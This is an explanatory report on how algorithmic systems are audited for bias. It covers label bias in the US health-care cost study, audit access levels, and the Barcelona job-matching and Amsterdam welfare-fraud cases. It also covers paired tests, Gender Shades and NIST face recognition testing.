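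*Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) defends inferring gender to estimate a figure for a group, but not to guess a particular person's gender. An auditor who must infer race should at least collect self-reports from a sample, use them to measure the method's errors, and test whether those errors are related to the decisions under audit. Even with these checks, the racial categories may be too broad. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) typically uses six, and *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) notes the criticism that these hide some groups' distinct disadvantages.

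### When the law permits collection

European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. The EU AI Act originally made an exception for providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, who needed the data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the exception to a new Article 4a. It now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems. They may process the data only where strictly necessary, a standard that Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* says negotiators reinstated. They must also meet six conditions:

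- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
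- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The article permits the newly covered organisations to look for bias but does not require them to. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties could also keep the data from an outside auditor, who might have to send code for the company to run and get back only the totals. The deletion rule could make it harder to repeat an audit a year later.

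### Why deleting the attribute does not work

Some developers respond to discrimination law by removing race or sex from the model's inputs, but the remaining inputs can still act as proxies.

Suppose an employer used to select 50% of applicants from group A and 30% from group B, purely out of prejudice. The groups are the same size, and the applicants come from two postcodes, one 90% A and the other 90% B. A developer trains a model on the old decisions, with postcode as the only input. The model predicts a 48% chance of selection for people from the first postcode and 32% for people from the second. Its average prediction is therefore 46.4% for group A and 33.6% for group B, so nearly two-thirds of the original gap remains. A model that also used schools, hobbies and career breaks could reproduce more of the gap.

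Deleting group membership from the data can even hurt everyone involved. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) describes a lender for whom the same fact, such as frequent moves, might be a sign of reliability in one group and of financial trouble in another. A lender that knows an applicant's group can tell who is likely to repay. Without that knowledge, the lender may consider every applicant too risky and approve nobody. The example is theoretical, and using group membership in this way could be unlawful disparate treatment.

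An auditor should therefore check what the remaining inputs reveal, including those that seem unrelated to people. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes G-AUDIT, a tool designed by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration to find such shortcuts before training. In one set of health records, G-AUDIT found that the clinical specialty carried a greater risk of bias than the patient's race or sex for several tasks. A flagged input is only a warning, since a model trained on the data may not use it.

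### The health-care cost study

Even with perfect demographic data, an auditor can reach the wrong conclusion if the label is wrong. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined software that US health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, tools of this kind were applied to about 200 million people a year. The software gave each patient a risk score and automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for the programme. Doctors were asked to consider those above the 55th.

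The researchers obtained the scores, inputs, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had on average 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

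The developer had excluded race from the inputs, but the label was faulty. The software predicted the cost of a patient's care in the following year, and its users treated the prediction as a measure of need. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that accurately predicted costs would underestimate how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distance from care, distrust and discrimination by doctors may all contribute to the difference in cost.

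The study's best-known figures, 17.7% and 46.5%, come from a simulation. Black patients made up 17.7% of those automatically identified for the programme. The researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy, which raised the Black share to 46.5%. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) attributes the increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the study's researchers tested that change separately and found a smaller effect.

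For that test, they trained three new models on the hospital's data, identical except for the label.

| Label | Black share of the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

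Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it ranked as highest risk. The change also made the model better at finding sick patients, though it became worse at finding expensive ones.

Human review corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. The share would have been 26.9% if doctors had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands.

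The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The experiment used past data, and the article does not report how patients fared under a revised product.

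### How a biased system passes an audit

An audit that checked the hospital's software against its own label, cost, would have found little wrong. Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs, so the scores were roughly calibrated. Comparing selection rates would have been misleading. Black patients were 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those automatically identified, so the software selected them about 1.6 times as often as White patients. An auditor who looked only at the impact ratio might have concluded that the software was biased in favour of Black patients.

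Error rates can fail in the same way. The table shows two invented groups that are equally ill but have unequal access to care. The software selects 80% of the high-cost patients in each group and nobody else.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sick | 200 | 200 |
| Sick and high-cost | 200 | 100 |
| Selected | 160 | 80 |
| True positive rate, with cost as the label | 80% | 80% |
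| False positive rate, with cost as the label | 0% | 0% |
| True positive rate, with sickness as the label | 80% | 40% |

With cost as the label, the software satisfies both equalized odds and predictive parity. A larger sample would not reveal the problem, because the 100 sick people whom group B's records miss count as correct rejections. The auditor needs a second measure of need, one that does not depend on spending.

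### Arrests and human judgements as labels

Arrest records raise a similar problem, because they depend on policing as well as crime. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people in each of two groups commit an offence, and police arrest a third of the offenders in one group and half in the other. The recorded rates are 10% and 15%. A tool trained on those records will rate the second group as riskier, and an audit that uses arrests as the label will find those ratings accurate. ProPublica's base rates for COMPAS also came from arrests, so they cannot show how much of the difference between Black and white defendants was due to behaviour and how much to enforcement.

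Adding an input can also do harm when the label is biased. If police patrol one district heavily, a defendant's address will help predict arrest even if it is only weakly related to offending. Removing the address would then make the tool look less accurate, though it might predict crime better. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines this problem using the health-care case.

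Other labels come from people's judgement. When annotators disagree about whether a post is abusive, developers often keep the majority's answer. If seven of ten annotators call a post harmless and the three who object belong to the group it mocks, the final label omits their view. A model can then match the labels equally well for every group and still miss abuse that some groups recognise.

High agreement between annotators can be misleading as well. Two annotators who each call 90% of posts harmless would agree on 82% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

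κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If they agree on 84%, kappa is 0.02 ÷ 0.18, or 0.11, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An auditor should ask for the individual answers and compare them by annotators' backgrounds. The comparison can show that the groups judge differently, but not whose judgement the system should follow.

### Does the label measure the right thing?

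Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), treat these cases as failures of measurement. Need, risk and suitability are constructs, qualities that nobody can observe directly. A developer has to infer them from things that can be observed, and an auditor can test the assumptions behind that inference. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, which the table applies to cost as a measure of medical need.

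| Aspect of validity | What the auditor asks | Cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the measure look plausible? | Yes, sicker people usually cost more |
| Content | Does it cover the whole construct? | No, it misses untreated illness |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures? | Broadly, but not equally for both races |
| Discriminant | Does it also capture something it shouldn't? | Yes, access to care |
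| Predictive | Does it predict related outcomes? | Fairly well overall |
| Hypothesis | Do expected patterns hold? | No, patients with equal scores are not equally sick |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Sick Black patients miss out on help |

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* is sceptical of such checks and argues that a conventional test of construct or predictive validity would have approved cost as a label. That claim is credible if the test considers only whether the label seems reasonable and its overall correlation. Checking for untreated illness, or comparing the health of Black and White patients with equal scores, would probably have exposed the problem. Both checks require the auditor to suspect that access to care differs by race, and to have health records as well as bills.

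The AEquity tool can help developers choose among labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a test of it on the health-care cost problem, in which 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased of three outcomes. Such a tool can compare only the labels it is given. If Black patients' illnesses are also less likely to be diagnosed, a count of recorded conditions will still understate their need. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to name each proxy and explain why it represents the underlying goal, which would at least show outsiders what the developer had assumed.

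### Outcomes that nobody observes

Some labels are missing because of the decision itself. Employers don't learn how rejected applicants would have performed, and lenders don't learn whether people they never lent to would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

In the CV screener example, suppose the employer can assess only the people it shortlisted. It knows that 48 of the 76 people selected from group B were qualified, but not how many of the 124 it rejected were. The true positive rate for group B could therefore be anywhere from 28% (48 out of 172), if everyone rejected was qualified, to 100%, if no one rejected was. For group A, with 240 qualified people selected and 300 applicants rejected, the range is 44% to 100%. These ranges overlap so much that the auditor cannot tell which group had the higher rate. Testing only the shortlisted applicants would not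 help, because the screener selected all of them and the rate would be 100% for both groups.

The most direct remedy is to accept some rejected applicants at random. If the employer interviewed 31 of the 124 and found three who were qualified, the auditor would estimate that 12 of the 124 were qualified. This gives the correct true positive rate of 80%, but the sample is so small that the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 95%. A larger sample would cost more, and a court cannot release defendants at random to find out who reoffends. Where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, an auditor can use the decisions of lenient judges to learn about defendants whom stricter ones would have detained. This method still provides no outcomes for defendants whom every judge detains.

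## Audits with access to records, code and staff

Obermeyer's team could trace the bias in the health-care software to the label it was trained to predict because the team had the hospital's scores, insurance claims and medical records. An auditor who could only submit data for invented patients and see their scores could not have compared those scores with how ill real patients were.

### Degrees of access

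*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. Black-box access lets an auditor only give the model inputs and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gave to its possible answers. White-box access gives the auditor the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and lets the auditor retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as source code, training data and the company's own test results. Records of past decisions and interviews with staff also belong in this last category.

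| Access | What the auditor can learn | What usually stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | How the system responds to chosen inputs | Why it responds that way, and how real people fared |
| Decision records | Whether results differed between groups of real people, and at which recorded stage | Whether software, staff or applicants' circumstances caused the difference |
| Training data and code | Which variables, labels and rules the developer used | Whether the company runs that code, and with what settings |
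| Model weights | How the model combines its inputs | What people do with the output |
| Interviews and observation | How staff search, read scores and depart from them | How often they do so |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can reveal a fault but can't rule one out, because nobody can try every input. The tests also cover the system only as a whole, so an auditor can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows what the test contains can adjust the system's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault.

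They illustrate the benefit of white-box access with a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. A white-box auditor can also train a second program to guess each user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the guesses are no better than chance, the chatbot is less likely to be adapting its answers to users' politics. An auditor could use the same method to test whether a model is picking up an applicant's sex, although chance-level guesses may only mean that the second program was too weak.

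Much of the paper's evidence for white-box access concerns hostile inputs and dangerous capabilities. For hiring or welfare software, the case for seeing data and decision records is stronger. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, since it works on every type of model and shows how the actual system behaves. Documents alone can't show this, because they may describe a different system from the one in use.

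Companies seldom offer outsiders more than black-box access unless the law makes them. Casper and colleagues suggest this is because a leak could expose trade secrets or help people misuse the model, and because an audit could reveal poor performance or careless management, which could damage the company's reputation and possibly create legal liability. When Google lobbied the European Union over the draft AI Act in 2021, it said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

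To reduce the risk of leaks, auditors can develop their tests on a mock version of the model and have the company run them on the real one, or they can work at the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement, much as nuclear inspectors visit sites. These arrangements don't remove a company's fear of what the auditor might find, which is harder to address.

### What published code leaves out

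X, the social media platform, published much of its recommendation code in 2023 and released a major update in 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the roughly 615,000-line release. They started from the timeline that users see and traced each decision back to the code and data that produced it.

They found 13 dead ends, places where working code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X did not publish. For example, the code reduces the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. The default factor is 0.75, but X can override it, so a reader cannot tell how large the reduction is in practice. The code also calls Grok, X's language model, to annotate posts, but the release does not show how Grok produces the annotations. The repository also still contained code from 2023 that the current system never runs.

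Bekavac and Mayer did not test for differences between groups, but a bias auditor would face the same obstacles. An auditor who suspected that X ranks posts in a minority dialect lower could find the line of code where Grok's output enters the ranking, but would then have to test Grok itself.

### An internal audit, step by step

A company's own staff can usually see far more than outsiders. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), by a group mostly from Google, describes an audit procedure for them called SMACTR, after the initials of its five stages. The audit takes place before launch and judges the product against the company's stated principles. The paper illustrates the procedure with two invented products, a smile detector that triggers the camera in a photo booth and a tool that screens for child abuse.

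1. Scoping. The product team supplies its requirements and the principles it is working to. The auditors review the intended use and write an assessment of whom it might harm, with hardly any contact with the system itself.
2. Mapping. The auditors record who built what and interview the engineers. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a product could fail and what would follow. If the child abuse tool raises a false alarm, it may separate a family. If it misses a case, a child may die.
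3. Artifact collection. The auditors check that the necessary documents exist, including a datasheet on how the team gathered its data and a model card on the model's purpose and its performance for different groups. The smile detector's datasheet shows that about 78% of the people in its photographs are 45 or younger. Where documents are missing, the auditors may be able to make the team write them.
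4. Testing. The auditors try inputs likely to cause the failures they have listed, compare results across groups, and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection. The auditors compare the results with the principles, agree on remedies with the engineers and file the evidence with a summary report. The company might retrain the smile detector on more varied photographs and make the automatic trigger optional. It might cancel the child abuse tool.

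This procedure's main advantage is that it can stop a product before it hurts anyone. However, Raji and colleagues do not specify how close to parity a product must come. They also acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company they are auditing, and warn against audits that merely manage its reputation. The paper explains how to run an audit, but because both products are invented, it does not measure how much bias an audit would catch.

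Later frameworks have mostly extended SMACTR rather than replaced it. CapAI and GAFAI, both from 2022, also define stages, roles and required documents. *AuditMAI* (2024) has similar steps but supports them with software, so that a new audit can start when the last one ends. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) credits SMACTR, CapAI and GAFAI with a repeatable workflow, but finds that no existing framework connects a company's rules, its live operating data and its audits well enough for continuous checking. This conclusion helps justify the new framework that the paper proposes.

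### A public employment agency in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, matches job seekers with employers. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy from September 2017 to September 2022.

She divides the process into seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, and the analyst turns the requirements into search terms. The analyst then searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, which returns matching profiles. The analyst draws up a shortlist from these, and the employer makes the final choice. Analysts can filter candidates by sex and age, and the agency keeps no record of which filters or keywords they use.

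The data contain no scores from the software, so the audit could not compare scores with final decisions. Galdón-Clavell instead compared groups at the stages the agency recorded: registration, matching, shortlisting, forwarding to employers and hiring. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shortlisting rates were less even.

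| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of matched candidates but 14.6% of the shortlist, so matched women reached the shortlist at less than half the rate of matched men. In 15 of the 20 sectors, women's share did not change significantly at this step, and in healthcare it rose.

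Disparities by origin widened between shortlisting and forwarding to employers. Candidates from other EU countries were shortlisted at 0.57 times the rate for Spanish candidates and forwarded at 0.39 times. For candidates from outside the EU, the ratio fell from 0.63 to 0.15, but the 0.15 is doubtful because the audit lists 242 people in this group, and forwarding even one of them would give a rate of 0.4%, not the reported 0.077%. Small numbers also limit the findings on non-binary candidates, who account for 285 records. Analysts shortlisted 3.5% of them, compared with 11.9% of men, a large gap. None were forwarded to an employer, but at the rate for Spanish candidates only one or two would have been.

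The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate halved over the same period, from about 18% to 9%, which alone would have cut the gap to about 3.3 points. Galdón-Clavell could not determine whether the agency had become fairer.

The records show that much of the disparity between men and women arose between matching and shortlisting. The cause is unclear because the records lack candidates' qualifications and experience, and neither the agency nor the auditor could see how TalentClue ranks people. A quarter of the records also lack the candidate's gender. The agency does not systematically record what happens after it sends a shortlist, which weakens the evidence for the apparent parity in hiring. The data include nobody over 55, although that age group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The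 agency may have excluded older people, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, had spent two years pursuing the data, model and code behind another European city's welfare system. When it asked Amsterdam for code and documents in 2023, the city handed them over immediately, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

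Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and returned only totals. The journalists therefore had to place some trust in the city, which could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. Lighthouse Reports nevertheless found no sign that anyone had altered the figures, which largely agreed with the city's internal reports.

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained its welfare model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 variables, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Staff had labelled more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of beneficiaries. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

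The city chose the false positive share as its standard of fairness because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. Unlike the false positive rate, this measure divides the number of people wrongly flagged in a group by the total number of people in that group. The table shows how the first version of the model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
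|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by every measure except the last. In a trial on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, which had no consequences for the applicants, the model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

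To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data, giving past cases more or less influence according to the applicant's nationality and the outcome. The difference in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But the two groups now differed more in the share of flagged people who were flagged wrongly, and the model became more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, a group the city had not checked.

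The live pilot ran from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, although the Pulitzer Center article gives March as the planned start. It covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. Both biases had reversed since the first trial. The model also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that warranted investigation. The two accounts differ on whether caseworkers also reviewed the same applications during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the model had replaced them, which would have left the city unable to compare the model's biases directly with theirs.

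Lighthouse Reports suspects that the cutoff for flagging people was too low, because cases worth investigating were much more common in the training data than in reality. A higher cutoff would have reduced the number of investigations, but the low cutoff doesn't readily explain why the biases reversed. Chance may have played a part. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22% excess would mean about 98 wrongly flagged women, a difference that could easily be random.

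The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023. He later said it would have been very hard to justify a model with "enormous bias". The model's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists it as out of use since September. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

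In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and advocates had asked the city to stop. It argued that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, an objection that no fairness metric could have resolved. After the pilot, the city went back to using caseworkers, even though it had found bias in their decisions.

### When staff choose which scores to follow

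An audit of the software alone misses what staff do with its advice, so it can overstate or understate the bias in final decisions. The table shows two invented welfare offices, each with 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B.

| | Office 1, group A | Office 1, group B | Office 2, group A | Office 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged by the software | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
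| Wrong flags that staff dismiss | 30 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Wrongly investigated | 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

Testing the software alone would find no bias in Office 1, where people from group B are three times as likely to face a wrongful investigation, but would find bias in Office 2, where staff happen to cancel it out. Replacing the software in Office 2 with a fairer model could create a disparity if staff kept their old habits.

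There is little evidence on what staff do with scores. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites two studies from child protection. One describes how workers can accept or override a screening tool's risk scores, and the other examines whether social workers change their own risk ratings after seeing an algorithm's. In the health-care case, doctors' choices barely changed the share of Black patients in the programme. That result is consistent with NIST's doubts about human oversight, but it comes from one hospital.

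To see how a score affects decisions, an auditor can ask staff to record their own judgement before they see it, then log the score, the final decision and the reason for any change. Interviews help to explain patterns in these records, and observation shows whether people work as they say they do. In Barcelona, analysts left no record of why they included or excluded anyone, so the auditor could not reconstruct their choices.

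### Systems built from several suppliers' parts

Audits are also harder when the software comes from several companies. Suppose an employer buys one program that reads CVs and another that ranks them. The first program correctly processes 95% of CVs from group A and 80% from group B. Failures often occur because it cannot handle foreign qualifications, and the employer never sees the CVs that fail. The second program selects 50% of the CVs it receives from group A and 45% of those from group B.

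Each supplier could truthfully report an impact ratio above four-fifths (0.8), with 0.84 for the reader and 0.90 for the ranker. Together, the two programs select 47.5% of group A and 36% of group B, a ratio of 0.76. Only someone with records from both could find the shortfall and see how much each program contributes.

Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents, found in searches in late 2024, on audits that look beyond a single model. They identify three places where auditors look for faults. The first is between the parts of one system, where a data transfer may garble patients' records before a diagnostic model reads them. The second is between a system and its surroundings, where doctors may misread its advice. The third is between AI systems, as when a commercial language model summarises patients' records for a separate program that predicts risk.

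The last arrangement is the hardest to audit. The language model's developer can test the model but may know little about the hospital, which sees the results but not how the model produced them. Davis and colleagues found that developers and the companies building on their models rarely worked together to trace a fault from one to the other. Only about a quarter of the documents discussed involving suppliers, and nearly two-thirds proposed a method without applying an existing one. In an audit of the drug company AstraZeneca, the company's reliance on outside partners for data and models limited what it and its auditors could check.

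Davis and colleagues contrast AI software with medical devices, for which an international audit programme gives regulators full access. A buyer of AI software has to negotiate for access, and is in the best position to do so before signing the contract. Galdón-Clavell recommends that public agencies refuse to deploy high-risk systems unless the supplier provides enough documentation, test results and operating data for an independent audit.

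## Tests from outside the company

Researchers, journalists and regulators who neither built nor bought a system have no contract that lets them ask for its records, so they have to infer bias from what the system does. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed five designs for such work, adapted from the studies social scientists use to detect discrimination by landlords and employers. One was to read a platform's code. The other four were to survey its users, scrape its pages, run fake accounts with software, and recruit people to carry out set tasks.

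Researchers in the older housing studies wanted to know how common discrimination was among landlords in general, so no single landlord mattered much. An audit of a search engine, by contrast, usually concerns one company, which may handle up to 98% of a country's searches and has good reason to resist being audited.

The table covers the main methods that work without inside access. It includes controlled test sets, which were not among the five designs.

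| Method | What goes in | What the auditor measures | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled test set | Items whose group and correct answer the auditor knows | Error rate for each group | Real cases may be harder, and companies can tune a product to a known test |
| Paired test | Two inputs alike except for a signal of group membership | How often the results differ, and in which direction | The signal may suggest other things, such as social class |
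| Automated accounts | Fake users with chosen profiles and habits | What the platform shows each account | The accounts may not behave like real people |
| Scraping | Repeated requests for pages or search results | What the site displays, and in what order | Many causes could explain a difference |
| Donated data | Real users' screens or histories | What people in each group received | Volunteers may be unusual, and their own choices affect what they see |

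### Paired tests and automated accounts

Suppose an auditor submits 500 CVs to a screener twice, once with a name common in group A and once with a name common in group B. The screener selects both versions of 180 CVs and neither version of 270. It selects only the A version of 32 CVs and only the B version of 18. The selection rates are therefore 42.4% and 39.6%. Only the 50 CVs with mixed results say anything about the effect of the name, so the test for chance uses those alone:

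z = (32 − 18) ÷ √(32 + 18) = 1.98

This is just large enough to be statistically significant. Two unrelated batches of 500 CVs with the same selection rates would give a z of only 0.9, because the CVs would vary. Pairing removes that variation, so the test can detect smaller disparities.

A paired test gives good evidence that the name caused any difference in results, because nothing else has changed. However, a name can suggest class or age as well as race, so an auditor should use several names for each group. A test that changes only the names can also miss indirect bias, such as a penalty for career gaps.

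Auditors can use automated accounts to apply the same idea to platforms that personalise what people see. Sandvig and colleagues noted that these accounts let an auditor study traits that real users may not want to discuss, such as poverty or HIV status. The main difficulty is noise. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing Algorithms*, describe platform content as dynamic and short-lived, so two accounts may receive different results only because they loaded a page at different moments. An auditor can run identical accounts side by side to measure this noise. If identical accounts differ in 8 results out of 100, and accounts that differ only in sex differ in 11, most of the variation is unrelated to sex.

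### Scraping and donated data

Scraping can be very simple. A journalist at *The Atlantic* found 76,897 film categories on Netflix by requesting its web addresses one after another. An auditor could use the same technique to check whether a recruitment site ranks women lower than men, but could not tell why from the rankings alone.

Ferrara proposes a test for rankings where the auditor can see the candidates' details but not the scoring formula. The test removes the parts of the ranking and the group variable that the candidates' recorded qualifications can predict, then checks whether the remainders are related. The relationship disappears if education fully explains why women rank lower, but remains if women still rank below men with the same qualifications. However, the effect of a relevant qualification missing from the records could look like bias.

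Donated data comes from volunteers who share their histories or install a browser extension that records what they see. Diakopoulos considers it more realistic than data from simulated users. It is also more reliable than people's recollections. Sandvig and colleagues cite surveys in which up to half the answers to sensitive questions were wrong. But if women receive fewer advertisements for senior jobs, donated data cannot easily show whether the platform treated them differently or responded to what they had clicked on before.

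Sandvig and colleagues preferred to recruit real people and give them set tasks, such as running the same search from different places. This gives the auditor some control without automated accounts. In an informal version, users of the travel site Priceline pooled their hotel bids and came to suspect that the site's "average bid" was false.

### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) audited software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the people in one existing benchmark and 7.4% in another, too few for a good test. So they built a new test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of it.

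A dermatologist assigned the person in each portrait one of six skin types, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves. They labelled sex from names, titles and appearance. They then submitted the portraits to products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

Microsoft's product misclassified 6.3% of the faces overall, but 20.8% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. The other two products misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women.

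Skin type was closely tied to country in this test, since only 3.1% of the European members had darker skin. Differences in lighting or cameras between parliaments could therefore have affected the results. Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose parliament has members with lighter and darker skin, and the disparity remained. The portraits were well lit and posed, so ordinary photographs could produce more errors.

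### After the companies were named

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The researchers also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table gives the error rates from both audits.

| Product and year of test | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
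|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2017 | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Microsoft, 2018 | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Face++, 2017 | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Face++, 2018 | 4.1% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| IBM, 2017 | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| IBM, 2018 | 17.0% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Amazon, 2018 | 31.4% | 1.3% | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| Kairos, 2018 | 22.5% | 1.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |

The companies named in 2018 improved most for the group they had served worst, and two of them outperformed the newcomers, Amazon and Kairos, by a wide margin. This suggests that publicity helped, but the comparison was not a controlled experiment. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their products may have been improving too. The named companies also knew what the test looked like, and better results on parliamentary portraits may not carry over to other photographs.

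Amazon objected that guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them. The distinction is fair. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested face recognition for NIST in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*. They complain that people had widely cited Gender Shades as evidence about face recognition, which it did not test.

### NIST's face recognition tests

Face recognition software compares two photographs and gives them a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system treats the photographs as showing the same person. It can make two kinds of error:

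False match rate = pairs of different people that reach the threshold ÷ all pairs of different people

False non-match rate = pairs of the same person that fall short ÷ all pairs of the same person

Developers choose to submit their software to NIST, which tests it as a black box on photographs that it keeps secret. For the 2019 report, Grother and colleagues tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US arrests, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. Only the arrest photographs were labeled by race. For the others, the researchers used country of birth in place of race and included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

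False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. False non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In the application photographs, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. But some algorithms developed in China produced few false matches among East Asians, which suggests that training data matters. Women had more false matches than men, and children and elderly people had more than middle-aged adults.

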